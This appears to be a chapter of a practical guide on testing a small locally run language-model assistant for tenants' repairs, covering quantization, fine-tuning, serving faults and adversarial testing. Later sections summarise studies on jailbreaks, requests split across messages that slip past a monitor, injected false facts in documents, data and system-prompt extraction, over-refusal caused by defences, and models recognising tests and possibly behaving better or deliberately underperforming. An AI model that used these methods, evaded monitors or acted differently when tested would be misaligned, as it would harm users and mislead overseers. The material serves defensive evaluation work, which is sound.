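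A shortcut is a rule that happens to give the right answer throughout the training data but fails elsewhere. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned three models to estimate the nutrients in meals described in English, and replying in English was always right during training. When the meals were described in other languages and the prompt asked for a reply in the same language, the models complied only 1.9% of the time, down from 77.3% before fine-tuning. Their average error in estimating nutrients still fell from 85.6 to 59.6, so a test that checked only the estimates would have missed the problem. Tang and colleagues call this forgetting, but a shortcut of always replying in English would also explain it.

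Held-out cases from the same source as the training data can't reveal a shortcut the model has learned, because the shortcut works on them too. For example, if a developer fine-tuned the repairs assistant on old tickets that all ended with a visit, it might learn to offer everyone a visit and still do well on held-out tickets of the same kind. The near misses described earlier are a better test, because one detail changes the right answer.

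### Guessing and unfamiliar messages

A language model can write a plausible reply whether or not the documents contain the answer, and some tests reward guessing. Suppose 40 of 300 test messages from tenants ask for something only staff can look up. One build refers all 40 tenants to staff, while another guesses every time and is right 10 times. If the test gives credit only for correct answers, the guessing build gets credit for 10 more messages. If those 40 messages are labeled "refer to staff", the cautious build passes all 40 and the guessing build passes none.

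Tang and colleagues also tested models on questions they shouldn't answer. Before fine-tuning, their nutrition models flagged 98.8% of messages that weren't about food. Afterwards they flagged only 22.6%, and one estimated the carbohydrates in "Hello, world!" This case is extreme because the training covered only one task. The developer of the repairs assistant should count two errors separately: answering when it should refer the tenant, and referring a tenant whose question it could have answered. A prompt that reduces the first error may increase the second.

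**Inputs that differ from those collected.** The overall score can fall when tenants start sending a different mix of messages, even if the build stays the same. Suppose the build gets 75% of boiler questions right and 92% of everything else. If boiler questions rise from 10% of messages in summer to 40% in winter, the overall score falls from 90.3% to 85.2%.

The developer can check for this by reweighting the old results to match the new mix. If the new score is still lower than the reweighted one, tenants may be asking new kinds of questions or wording old ones differently. The Warsaw chatbot described earlier had this problem when students' questions replaced generated ones.

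Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes a test of an assistant on Singapore Airlines' website. Resaro, a testing company, used 2,800 questions, including versions of the airline's own test questions with misspellings or synonyms. It suggests that testers continue after release by picking real messages that differ as much as possible from the original test set and writing correct answers for them. This is a good way to find new failures, but not to estimate how common they are.

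### Right answers from the wrong document

A correct answer can hide a search fault, as in the earlier example where the assistant explained boiler pressure correctly after fetching a document about fences.

Resaro therefore scored the final answer separately from the steps that produced it. A language model split each reply and each reference answer into individual claims. Precision (P) is the share of the reply's claims that the reference answer supports, and recall (R) is the share of the reference answer's claims that appear in the reply. The F1 score combines them:

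F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a reply makes five claims, three of which match a reference answer with four, then precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67. None of these figures depends on which documents the search program found. Resaro used three more measures to check whether the program fetched all the necessary documents, whether it also fetched irrelevant ones, and whether the fetched documents support the reply. The company doesn't publish the airline's scores, so the test is useful as a method but doesn't show how common the fault is.

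For the repairs assistant, the labels name the document that contains each answer, so a script can check whether the assistant fetched it. Suppose the build gives 270 acceptable answers but didn't fetch the right document for 24 of them. The developer can change a fact in a test copy of each of those documents, such as who pays for a broken window, and ask the question again. If the answer stays the same, the assistant isn't using the document. The developer should then fix the search before changing the prompt.

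### Answers that change between runs

Setting the temperature to 0, which turns off random word choice, doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on how the software groups the calculations. When two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change the rest of the reply.

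Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* that answers from one type of 8-bit build depended on which other questions the software processed in the same batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed 57–119% as many answers as compressing the model did. A 4-bit format called NF4 didn't have this problem.

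Individual answers can change without a change in overall quality. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 8-bit builds of three small models with the originals. The verdict on whether a reply was harmful changed for 3–10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful replies didn't change significantly.

If the association tests messages one at a time but the workstation handles several tenants at once, the developer should run the same cases both ways. A difference in the overall score would be a reason to test under realistic load. The developer should fix any difference in the emergency answers, even if the score stays the same.

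### Prompt changes that help one task and harm another

Adding sensible general advice to a prompt can make an assistant worse at its main job. In a study first released in January 2026, Commey tested several prompts on 4-bit builds of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The models had to extract information in a strict data format, answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow instructions. There were 30 cases for each task:

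| Model and task | Basic prompt | With generic rules added | With the full "improved" system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen, document answers | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama, document answers | 19 | 22 | 16 |
| Llama, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 |

Adding generic rules helped Qwen with extraction but cut its acceptable document answers from 26 to 9. With the same rules, Llama gave three more acceptable document answers, a difference that could easily be luck. A developer who tested only extraction would have kept the full prompt for both models, making both worse at the task most like the repairs assistant's.

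The size of these effects depends on the scoring. The document test checked for citations and expected words, so some of Qwen's 21 failures with the generic rules may have been correct answers in the wrong form. In an earlier run on 20 extraction cases, Llama passed all of them with the basic prompt and 18 with the improved one. In the larger test, which includes those cases, Llama passed none of those 20 with the basic prompt, probably because the later checks were stricter about format. The developer should therefore read a sample of the new failures before undoing a prompt change.

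### Quantization

Quantization to 4 bits rounds each parameter to one of sixteen values. The errors usually have little effect, but this varies with the model, the task and the rounding method.

*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On average, 8-bit builds lost less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. Among the 4-bit methods, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9.

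Long inputs increased the losses. At 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the average loss from 4-bit compression reached 23 points on tests of finding information in a text. On a multilingual version of these tests, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points with NF4, while Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Across the models, scores fell by 2.1–4.6 points in English with 4-bit methods, but by 14 points in other widely used languages with NF4. The association's prompts are only a few thousand tokens long, so it has more reason to worry about language than length.

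In other tests, quantized models often performed nearly as well as the originals. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a 4-bit build of Qwen 3.5 9B completed 80.0% of tasks, compared with 81.3% for the 16-bit original. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit builds mostly stayed within 2.5% of the originals' accuracy, and that larger models usually lost less accuracy at 4 bits than smaller ones.

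A build with more bits can still perform worse. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B answered 95.3% of questions correctly at 16 bits, 92.1% at 4 bits and only 65.1% at 8 bits. A developer who switched from the 4-bit build to the 8-bit one as a precaution would have made the system much less accurate.

**Effects on refusals.** Ordinary quality scores can miss a change in what a model refuses. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 45 compressed builds of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Nine kept their scores on a measure of text quality, or improved them, while their refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The table gives the largest change in refusals for each format, in either direction, according to a model judge:

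| Format | Nominal bits | Builds | Largest change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

The formats whose names begin with Q are common in llama.cpp, a free program for running models locally. Kaya also found no significant change in refusals with Q4_K_M in the two models tested. Q4_K_M is therefore a reasonable choice for the association, though neither study included a 14-billion-parameter model.

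Compression can also make a model refuse more. In Kaya's tests, the usual 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. In contrast, Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ builds of the same model refused harmful requests 21–23 percentage points less often. The two studies used different prompts and formats, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

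To find out why refusals changed, Kaya added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors, and their effects on refusals averaged close to zero. When Kaya scaled the real rounding errors up or down, the change in refusals grew or shrank roughly in proportion. The pattern of the errors therefore mattered as well as their size, which is why two 4-bit files of the same model can behave differently.

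Counting refusals can exaggerate how much compression increases harmful compliance. Abbas and colleagues first used a script that searched the start of each reply for 30 phrases. It found only a third of the refusals in a sample labelled by people, partly because one model family used curly apostrophes that the script didn't recognise. The sample deliberately included many refusals the script was known to have missed, and the script found 60% of the others. With an improved script, 4-bit compression seemed to reduce refusals by 4.7 points. After they corrected the results using human labels, harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points, because a reply that doesn't refuse isn't always helpful to an attacker.

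The developer should compare the compressed build with the original on the same messages, as in the earlier 16-bit and 4-bit comparison, including the harmful requests and the legitimate requests that closely resemble them. If the 4-bit build is worse, trying another 4-bit file costs less than buying a larger machine.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities that the training examples don't exercise. Tang and colleagues compared 19 fine-tuned models with the originals and found an average loss of 33.2 points on tests of general abilities. Models trained for mathematics, for example, followed 52.7% of instructions, down from 71.3%.

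Such large losses aren't inevitable. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. With smaller adjustments and fewer examples per step, the model scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on a set of older abilities. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that training only 0.5% of the parameters lowered Qwen3-8B's scores on three general tests by at most 2.6 points.

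One selection rule that Joshi and colleagues describe would suit the association. The developer decides how large a loss on older abilities is acceptable, then picks the settings that most improve performance on the new task without exceeding that limit. This requires testing older abilities throughout development. For the repairs assistant, those abilities would include asking for missing details, declining questions and using the booking tool.

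**Loss of refusals.** In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a model's refusals even when the training data was harmless. Cao, Lyu and colleagues found the same in much newer models (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They fine-tuned eight models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of these, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 points.

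The type of fine-tuning data affected how often the model complied with harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of them before fine-tuning, 34–59% after a light form of fine-tuning on general instructions or coding examples, and no more than 1.4% after the same training on maths problems or medical questions. *RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that training on maths problems substantially weakened the same model's refusals. Cao and colleagues also found that compliance differed by up to 26 points between runs that used the same model and data but different random seeds.

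Measurements of internal activity suggest that the fine-tuned models still recognised harmful requests. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activity separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 fine-tuned versions, without retraining, when applied at the end of the user's request. When applied just before the reply began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weaker refusals. Fine-tuning seems to have disrupted the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it.

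Old repair tickets resemble general instructions more than maths problems, so a developer who trains on them should expect some risk. The developer should compare each newly trained model with the original on harmful requests, requests that closely resemble them, and older tasks. If refusals have weakened, the developer could try gentler training settings first. The assistant may also work well enough without fine-tuning, given documents and a good prompt.

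### Serving software

The same model file can give different results in different inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its replies. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) tested five models in five engines and a reference program, using the same prompts and hardware. DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B solved 78.5% of a set of school maths problems in the reference program but 61.9% in Ollama. Qwen3 30B's score on the same problems varied by only 0.1 points.

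**Wrong chat template.** Ollama was adding a second start marker to prompts that already had one from the chat template, the conversation format used in training. Removing the extra marker raised Llama 3.1 8B's maths score by 8.3 points. In *Knowledge Packs* (2026), leaving the template out lowered the scores of two models with 8 billion parameters by 5.5 and 6.0 points. The developer can check for these faults by printing the exact input that reaches the model and comparing it with the model maker's example.

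**Different sampling settings.** Ollama also applied a repetition penalty of 1.1 by default, which makes the model less likely to reuse words. Turning it off raised the DeepSeek model's maths score by 11.7 points. Defaults may differ between engines or change in later versions, so the developer should set every sampling option explicitly.

**Shortened context.** An engine limits how many tokens the model can use at once. Ollama's *Context length* gives a default of about 4,000 tokens for graphics cards with less than 24 gigabytes of memory, 32,000 for those with 24 to 48, and 256,000 above that. Another page of Ollama's documentation gives 4,096 tokens without mentioning memory. According to Docker's *Configuration options*, its model software defaults to 4,096 tokens with the llama.cpp engine and to the model's maximum with the vLLM engine.

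FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation* explains that Ollama gives no error or visible warning when it drops the oldest messages from an overlong prompt. Suppose the repairs assistant has a limit of 4,096 tokens, and its system prompt and retrieved passages use 3,100. That leaves about 1,000 for the conversation and reply, so after a few messages the assistant may lose the one that described the leak. Single-message tests would never reveal this. The developer can run `ollama ps` to see the limit in use, then mention a flat number at the start of a long test conversation and ask for it at the end.

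Inference engines can give different results even with matching settings, because they calculate differently. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing one internal component of a single engine altered the text on 39–55% of prompts. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026), one model gave the same reply on NVIDIA and AMD graphics cards for only 1 of 128 prompts, though its accuracy barely changed.

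Installation faults can be worse. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) describes an old installation that gave wrong results for newer models without an error message. It's best to test on the workstation that will serve tenants. If the score is unexpectedly low, the developer can run about 50 development cases in another engine and see which answers change.

### From symptom to cause

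The developer should run these confirming tests on development cases, changing one thing at a time.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Good overall score but many failures in one group | Weak group | Draw more cases from that group |
| Good score on cases like the training data but failures on near misses | Shortcut | Change only the detail that should change the answer |
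| Lower score on recent messages | Different mix or new kinds of message | Reweight the old results to the new mix and see if a gap remains |
| Confident answers to questions the documents can't answer | Guessing | Mix answerable and unanswerable questions, and count both kinds of error |
| Correct answer but the right document is missing | Search fault hidden by the model's own knowledge | Change the fact in a test copy of the document |
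| Same message passes once and fails once | Random word choice or the effect of other requests | Set the temperature to 0, then run the cases singly and together |
| One task improves after a prompt change and another gets worse | Conflicting instructions | Remove the new lines one at a time and test every task |
| Compressed build loses accuracy or changes what it refuses | Quantization | Run the original and another 4-bit file on the same cases |
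| Better results on the trained task but worse results or fewer refusals elsewhere | Fine-tuning | Run the model from before fine-tuning on the same cases |
| Score far below the same model's score in another engine | Wrong template or default settings | Compare the exact inputs and sampling settings |
| Failures late in long conversations | Shortened context | Raise the limit and repeat the conversation |

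## Failures that adversarial tests reveal

In most published attacks on small open-weight models, testers try to make the model produce harmful content, such as instructions for making drugs. Few people will ask a repairs assistant for that, but the results still matter to the association because they show how far a developer can rely on a model to refuse. If the model can see another tenant's address, its refusal may be the only safeguard against disclosing it.

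### Single messages and added filters

Pratap and colleagues audited six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, running them on one workstation through Ollama. They sent each model 100 jailbreaks from more than 40 public sources, which were fluent requests that relied on tricks such as role play. With no added defence, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6 refused all 100. Phi-4, which is the same size as the repairs assistant's model, complied with 24, and Granite 4.1 complied with 56.

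The team then put five filters in front of the models, one at a time. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Filter | What it does | Six-model average | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 13.3% | 24% | 56% |
| SmoothLLM | Swaps random characters in ten copies of the message and takes a majority vote | 15.2% | 38% | 49% |
| Erase-and-Check | Deletes part of the message and checks the rest | 13.2% | 20% | 43% |
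| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Hides 30% of the text and has the model fill it in | 10.7% | 36% | 28% |
| Semantic Smoothing | Rewrites the message in seven ways | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% |
| Perplexity Filtering | Looks for statistically unusual text | 11.5% | 11% | 52% |

Most of these filters work best against attacks that contain strange strings of characters, which fluent requests lack. The perplexity detector flagged nothing in 3,000 checks. Paraphrasing a message doesn't help either, because the request keeps its harmful meaning.

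In 11 of the 30 pairs of model and filter, attacks succeeded more often with the filter than without it. That count probably overstates how often the filters helped attacks. Erase-and-Check and Perplexity Filtering, as the audit describes them, only block messages, so they shouldn't make a model more likely to comply. Yet 5 of the 11 increases occurred with these two filters, so those increases must have another cause, such as random variation between runs or mistakes by the judge. The largest increase, from 24% to 38% for Phi-4 with SmoothLLM, has a p-value of about 0.03, which is weak evidence because it is the largest of 30 comparisons.

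There is better evidence that a filter's effect depends on the model. Self-Denoised Smoothing halved Granite's compliance but didn't help Phi-4. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports a similar split when a model paraphrased each message before answering it. Successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 9 of 20 to 1, while those on Mistral-7B rose from 10 to 12. Developers therefore need to test the filter with the model they plan to use. In the audit, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of filter, since four models did better with no filter than Phi-4 or Granite did with any.

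### Long conversations

That ranking of models didn't hold for longer attacks. Pratap and colleagues also ran 1,000 conversations with each model in which a harmful request was split into four harmless-looking messages. On average, 42% of these attacks succeeded:

| Model | Single messages, no filter | Four-message conversations, with a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 | 0% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 0% | 21.0% |
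| Qwen 3.6 | 0% | 34.9% |
| Phi-4 | 24% | 56.1% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 75.7% |

The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the attacks were different and a program was monitoring the longer conversations. But a monitor could hardly have caused DeepSeek-R1's jump from 0% to 76%. *MultiBreak* (2026) also found that attacks with more messages succeeded more often on the same kinds of harmful request.

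The monitor raised an alarm in 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the other conversations, so its alarms did not indicate that an attack had worked. Each message looked innocent on its own, and the monitor mostly failed to detect the attack they formed together.

Pratap and colleagues used prompts that were already public and didn't revise them after a refusal, so a determined attacker would probably do better. They used an automated classifier, Llama Guard 3, to classify which attacks had succeeded, although three people checked some of its classifications. The audit also didn't measure how often the filters made models refuse harmless requests, so even the filters that seemed to help might be unusable.

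If the association tests only with single messages, it could badly misjudge a model. At least some of the attempts at each goal should be full conversations.

### Why attack rates can't be ranked together

One model can have several attack success rates, depending on how harmful replies are counted, so looking up a single rate isn't enough to choose a model. Niloy and Rahaman sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, also through Ollama. Phi-4 gave a fully or partly harmful reply to 20.0% of them and a fully harmful one to 2.8%. A script that looked for refusal phrases gave a rate of 11.2%. The main judge was Phi-4 itself, so it graded its own replies as well as the other models', and nobody had yet checked its grades against human labels.

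A model's resistance to jailbreak attacks can also depend heavily on other parts of the build, such as the system prompt. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept each attack fixed and changed only the system prompt, giving the model one of five personalities. One attack's success rate rose from 2% to 58% on Llama-2-7B, while another's fell from 54% to 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. At least one personality made the attack more successful in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack.

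Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues tried 15 popular role prompts on Llama-2-13B, for which the attack normally worked 14% of the time. A philosophy tutor prompt raised this rate by 50 percentage points, and a performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. Rewording a prompt could also change the rate. One personality description gave a rate of 6%, but ten paraphrases of it averaged 18%.

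The models were older, and each rate came from only about 50 requests, so small differences mean little. But the study supports rerunning all the tests, including the attacks, after any change to the system prompt. Plain harmful requests wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the models refused all of them whatever the personality.

Together, the two studies give these rates for Llama-3.1-8B:

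| Study | Attack and set-up | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niloy and Rahaman | 250 prompts of five kinds | Fully harmful reply | 0.4% |
| Niloy and Rahaman | The same replies | Fully or partly harmful reply | 18.4% |
| Niloy and Rahaman | The same replies | No refusal phrase found | 40.8% |
| Park and colleagues | AutoDAN, default set-up | GPT-4's verdict | 54% |
| Park and colleagues | AutoDAN, one of the personalities | GPT-4's verdict | 2% |
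| Park and colleagues | LAA, default set-up | GPT-4's verdict | 90% |

Some of this spread is measurement error. At least 49 of the 102 replies behind the 40.8% figure were refusals that the script missed because they contained curly apostrophes. But most of the spread comes from real differences in the attack, the set-up and the definition of success. In *GUARD-SLM*, Mia, Molto and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on Llama-2-7B and got success rates from 0% to 99%.

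Multi-message attacks require testers to make more choices, such as how many messages to send and when to stop. *MT-JailBench* (2026) found that the success rates of these attacks changed substantially depending on the judge that scored them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, doesn't compare published rates for such attacks because the studies differ in too many ways.

Comparisons within one study are more informative. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the company Scale gave six models the same 1,849 prompts. An open-weight model did worst, giving harmful help with cyberattacks on 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed under 16%, and the best two were under 1%. Scale sells this kind of testing, and it used single messages and had a model judge the responses, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It suggests that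 someone who downloads an open-weight model shouldn't assume it refuses as reliably as a hosted one. The results don't show which model would best protect a tenant's address, since none of the prompts tested that.

### Instructions hidden in documents and tool results

Attacks can also reach the model through retrieved documents, which it may treat as trusted, as *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains.

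In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models write industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries and inspection reports, from documents or prompts containing malicious instructions. In 3,000 trials, the attacks succeeded 84–90% of the time against three open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 56% against GPT-4o and 11% against a Claude Sonnet model. Instructions hidden in the document worked less often (57%) than those added to the end of the prompt (73%).

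The most successful attacks were instructions to replace a true fact with a false one. Even the Claude model followed these instructions in 45% of the trials that used them. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like an ordinary correction. For the association, the equivalent would be a leaflet that gets the assistant to give out the wrong phone number.

These trials skipped the search step, which overstates the risk because a search program doesn't pass on every document that attackers have altered. In *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), the search program still passed on about four in five. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested planted documents in a standard retrieval system, and the attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios with GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 with Llama 4.

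Getting a model to misuse a tool seems harder than getting it to write something false. Llama-3.1-8B followed 86% of the injections in Watson and colleagues' trials. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), where the open-weight models ran locally at 4 bits, plain injected commands got the same model to make a harmful tool call 13% of the time. These commands almost never worked on the other models.

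In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) ran a larger test of tool use. They gave 15 open-weight models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer, simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The models carried out 2,322 of 13,935 injected instructions, or 17%. Gemma-4-12B followed 38%, while the smallest Gemma 4 model followed less than 1%.

A model may follow few injected instructions because it is bad at using tools. Llama-3.1-8B followed only 4% of the injected instructions, but it also completed only 18% of the users' tasks. Qwen3.5-9B is a better example of resistance, since it completed 84% of the tasks and followed 12% of the injections. The developer should therefore report the task completion rate alongside the injection rate.

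How often attacks succeed also depends on their goal. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested seven models, including the recent Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3. On simulated tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks aimed at a fixed target succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on the first try. On the same benchmark, attacks aimed at an incorrect result close to what the user wanted succeeded 3–16% of the time, and 8–32% within three tries. The association's suite should include some attacks of this second kind, such as one that tries to get the right repair booked for the wrong day.

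### Leaks from documents and system prompts

*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a document collection an attacker can copy by asking questions. The researchers tried six attacks on four collections, allowing 200 questions each. Against Qwen-3-8B, the best attack on each collection reached 54–70% of the theoretical maximum, in which every question reveals a full set of new passages. The highest figure was for a collection of company emails.

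They found that leakage is roughly the product of two rates:

leakage ≈ share of questions that make the model repeat its passages × share of the maximum number of new passages that the search program finds

For example, one attack on the emails got Qwen-3-8B to repeat passages for 14% of questions, and the search found 85.5% of the maximum. Multiplying these rates gives 12%, close to the measured 10.4%. A developer can reduce either rate, but this may make the assistant less useful. Having another model summarise the passages first reduced leakage significantly, but the answers then stuck less closely to the documents. Models that were better at following instructions also tended to leak more, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

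Filters worked well until the attackers changed their wording. In a test with DeepSeek-V3, a filter that checked the purpose of each question cut leakage from known attacks to 2% or less. Zhang and colleagues then disguised the request as a harmless task, and leakage rose to as much as 60%. Leakage still reached 30% when a second filter checked the replies.

Most of the association's 400 documents are rules that tenants are allowed to read, so copying them would do little harm, but copying an old letter that names a tenant could do more. The developer should assume that anybody who can use the assistant can read everything it searches, and should remove such letters before release.

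Attackers can also extract the system prompt. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports that, with its defence in place, a known attack recovered exact copies of no more than 2% of system prompts. This is encouraging, but it covers only one attack on one older model. Keeping passwords and personal data out of the prompt is easier than preventing every leak, and it limits the harm if the prompt does leak.

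### Refusals caused by defences

Defences can also make a model refuse legitimate requests. One of the simplest is a self-reminder, a passage in the system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests. In Niloy and Rahaman's test, it cut successful attacks from 10 of 20 to 2 on one model and from 9 to 1 on another. But they scored the replies with the unreliable script and didn't measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

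*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, though on a different type of language model. A self-reminder raised these refusals by 8 percentage points, and a similar defence raised them by 16. With both defences, refusals of ordinary science, maths and coding questions stayed below 1% on average. A developer who tested only ordinary messages would have thought the defences had no drawbacks, so the test suite also needs harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones.

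Separate filter models vary widely in how often they block safe content. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), Llama Guard rejected only 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%). *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 such models and found that some, including Llama Guard 2 and the ShieldGemma series, blocked large amounts of safe content.

A filter against prompt injection can stop fixed attacks but miss adaptive ones, and it can also make the model less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter called PIGuard with DeepSeek-v4-Pro. PIGuard stopped every attack from a fixed list, but adaptive attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time, more often than the fixed attacks had without a filter. PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

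Wrongful refusals add up when a developer combines filters, because any one filter can block a message. If three filters each wrongly block 2% of messages, independently of one another, together they wrongly block 5.9% (1 − 0.98³). That would be about 18 of the association's conversations a day.

Combined safeguards can wrongly refuse more requests than their separate results suggest. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) combined seven safeguards around an older model with 7 billion parameters. Based on the separate results, they expected a wrongful refusal rate of 60%, but the full set produced 83%. One filter model by itself cut the main attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no clear difference against that attack. A second kind of attack got past the filter model 19% of the time.

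The association should add one defence at a time and rerun the attacks, the near-twins and a sample of ordinary messages. If a filter doesn't reduce the number of goals reached, the developer should take it out.

### Limiting what the assistant can do

Since neither refusals nor filters are dependable, the safest approach is to make the worst outcomes impossible even when an attack fools the model. Xu and colleagues tested one such system, in which the model commits to a list of actions based on the user's request before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then blocks any action whose recipient, amount or other important detail doesn't appear in that request. None of the 13,935 attacks in their tests succeeded.

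Asking the models to write their own security rules was less reliable. Three defences that do this let through 214 to 676 attacks. A fourth, in which the model writes a program for the whole task, let through only 20, but some models often failed to write a program that ran.

Xu and colleagues' method reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 59% to 28%, largely because small models planned badly when they had to commit to every action in advance. The association would probably see a much smaller drop, because its assistant has only one tool and most bookings need a single action. The booking software can take the tenant's name and flat from the login instead of from the model, reject a second visit for the same fault, and have the tenant confirm the time. A successful injection could then do little more than propose a visit that the tenant didn't want.

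These limits don't control what the assistant writes. Xu and colleagues' system doesn't defend against an injection that only changes the wording of a reply, and the contractor in the association's threat model needs to do no more than that. Staff should therefore read every leaflet before adding it to the documents, and the developer should keep testing whether planted text can change the assistant's advice.

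## What a developer's own tests cannot establish

Even if the repairs assistant meets all three pass marks and no attack reveals a tenant's address, some doubts would remain no matter who ran the tests. Others exist only because the tester also built the assistant, and a small team can reduce those with little effort.

### Limits of any test

A sealed test with no serious failures limits the likely failure rate only for messages like the ones sampled. A failed search for attacks is harder to interpret, because the attackers may have been weak. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak that worked across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used a coding agent to write software that kept applying the jailbreak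 throughout long tasks. Testers who tried only simple prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI says that such a test supports only a narrow claim about simple prompts. Similarly, the association can report that a tester with 20 hours and the system prompt didn't get an address, but it can't report that nobody could.

People also use a system differently after its release. If the assistant works well, the association might close its phone line on Sundays, and more emergencies would reach the assistant. The build would be the same, but its earlier test results would make it look safer than it was.

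### When a model recognises a test

Developers who rely on tests assume that a model treats a test case like a real message. Researchers call the ability to tell the two apart evaluation awareness. A model with this ability might behave better during tests than in service, or deliberately do badly on the tests.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use, using questions such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The models' AUC ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 would mean guessing. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company. This shows that the models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they do so unprompted or act on it.

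Small models are worse at telling tests from real requests. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open-weight models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Those with up to 2 billion scored close to chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Much of this ability seems to come from recognising the format of test questions. When the researchers mixed formats, so that some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual, the best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 0.644 to 0.491.

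A model may also pick up such cues without mentioning them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In all six, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activity, with an AUC above 0.7. But at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign that it had noticed a test. The classifier may have partly detected differences in style, since the real prompts came from chat logs and the test prompts from benchmarks.

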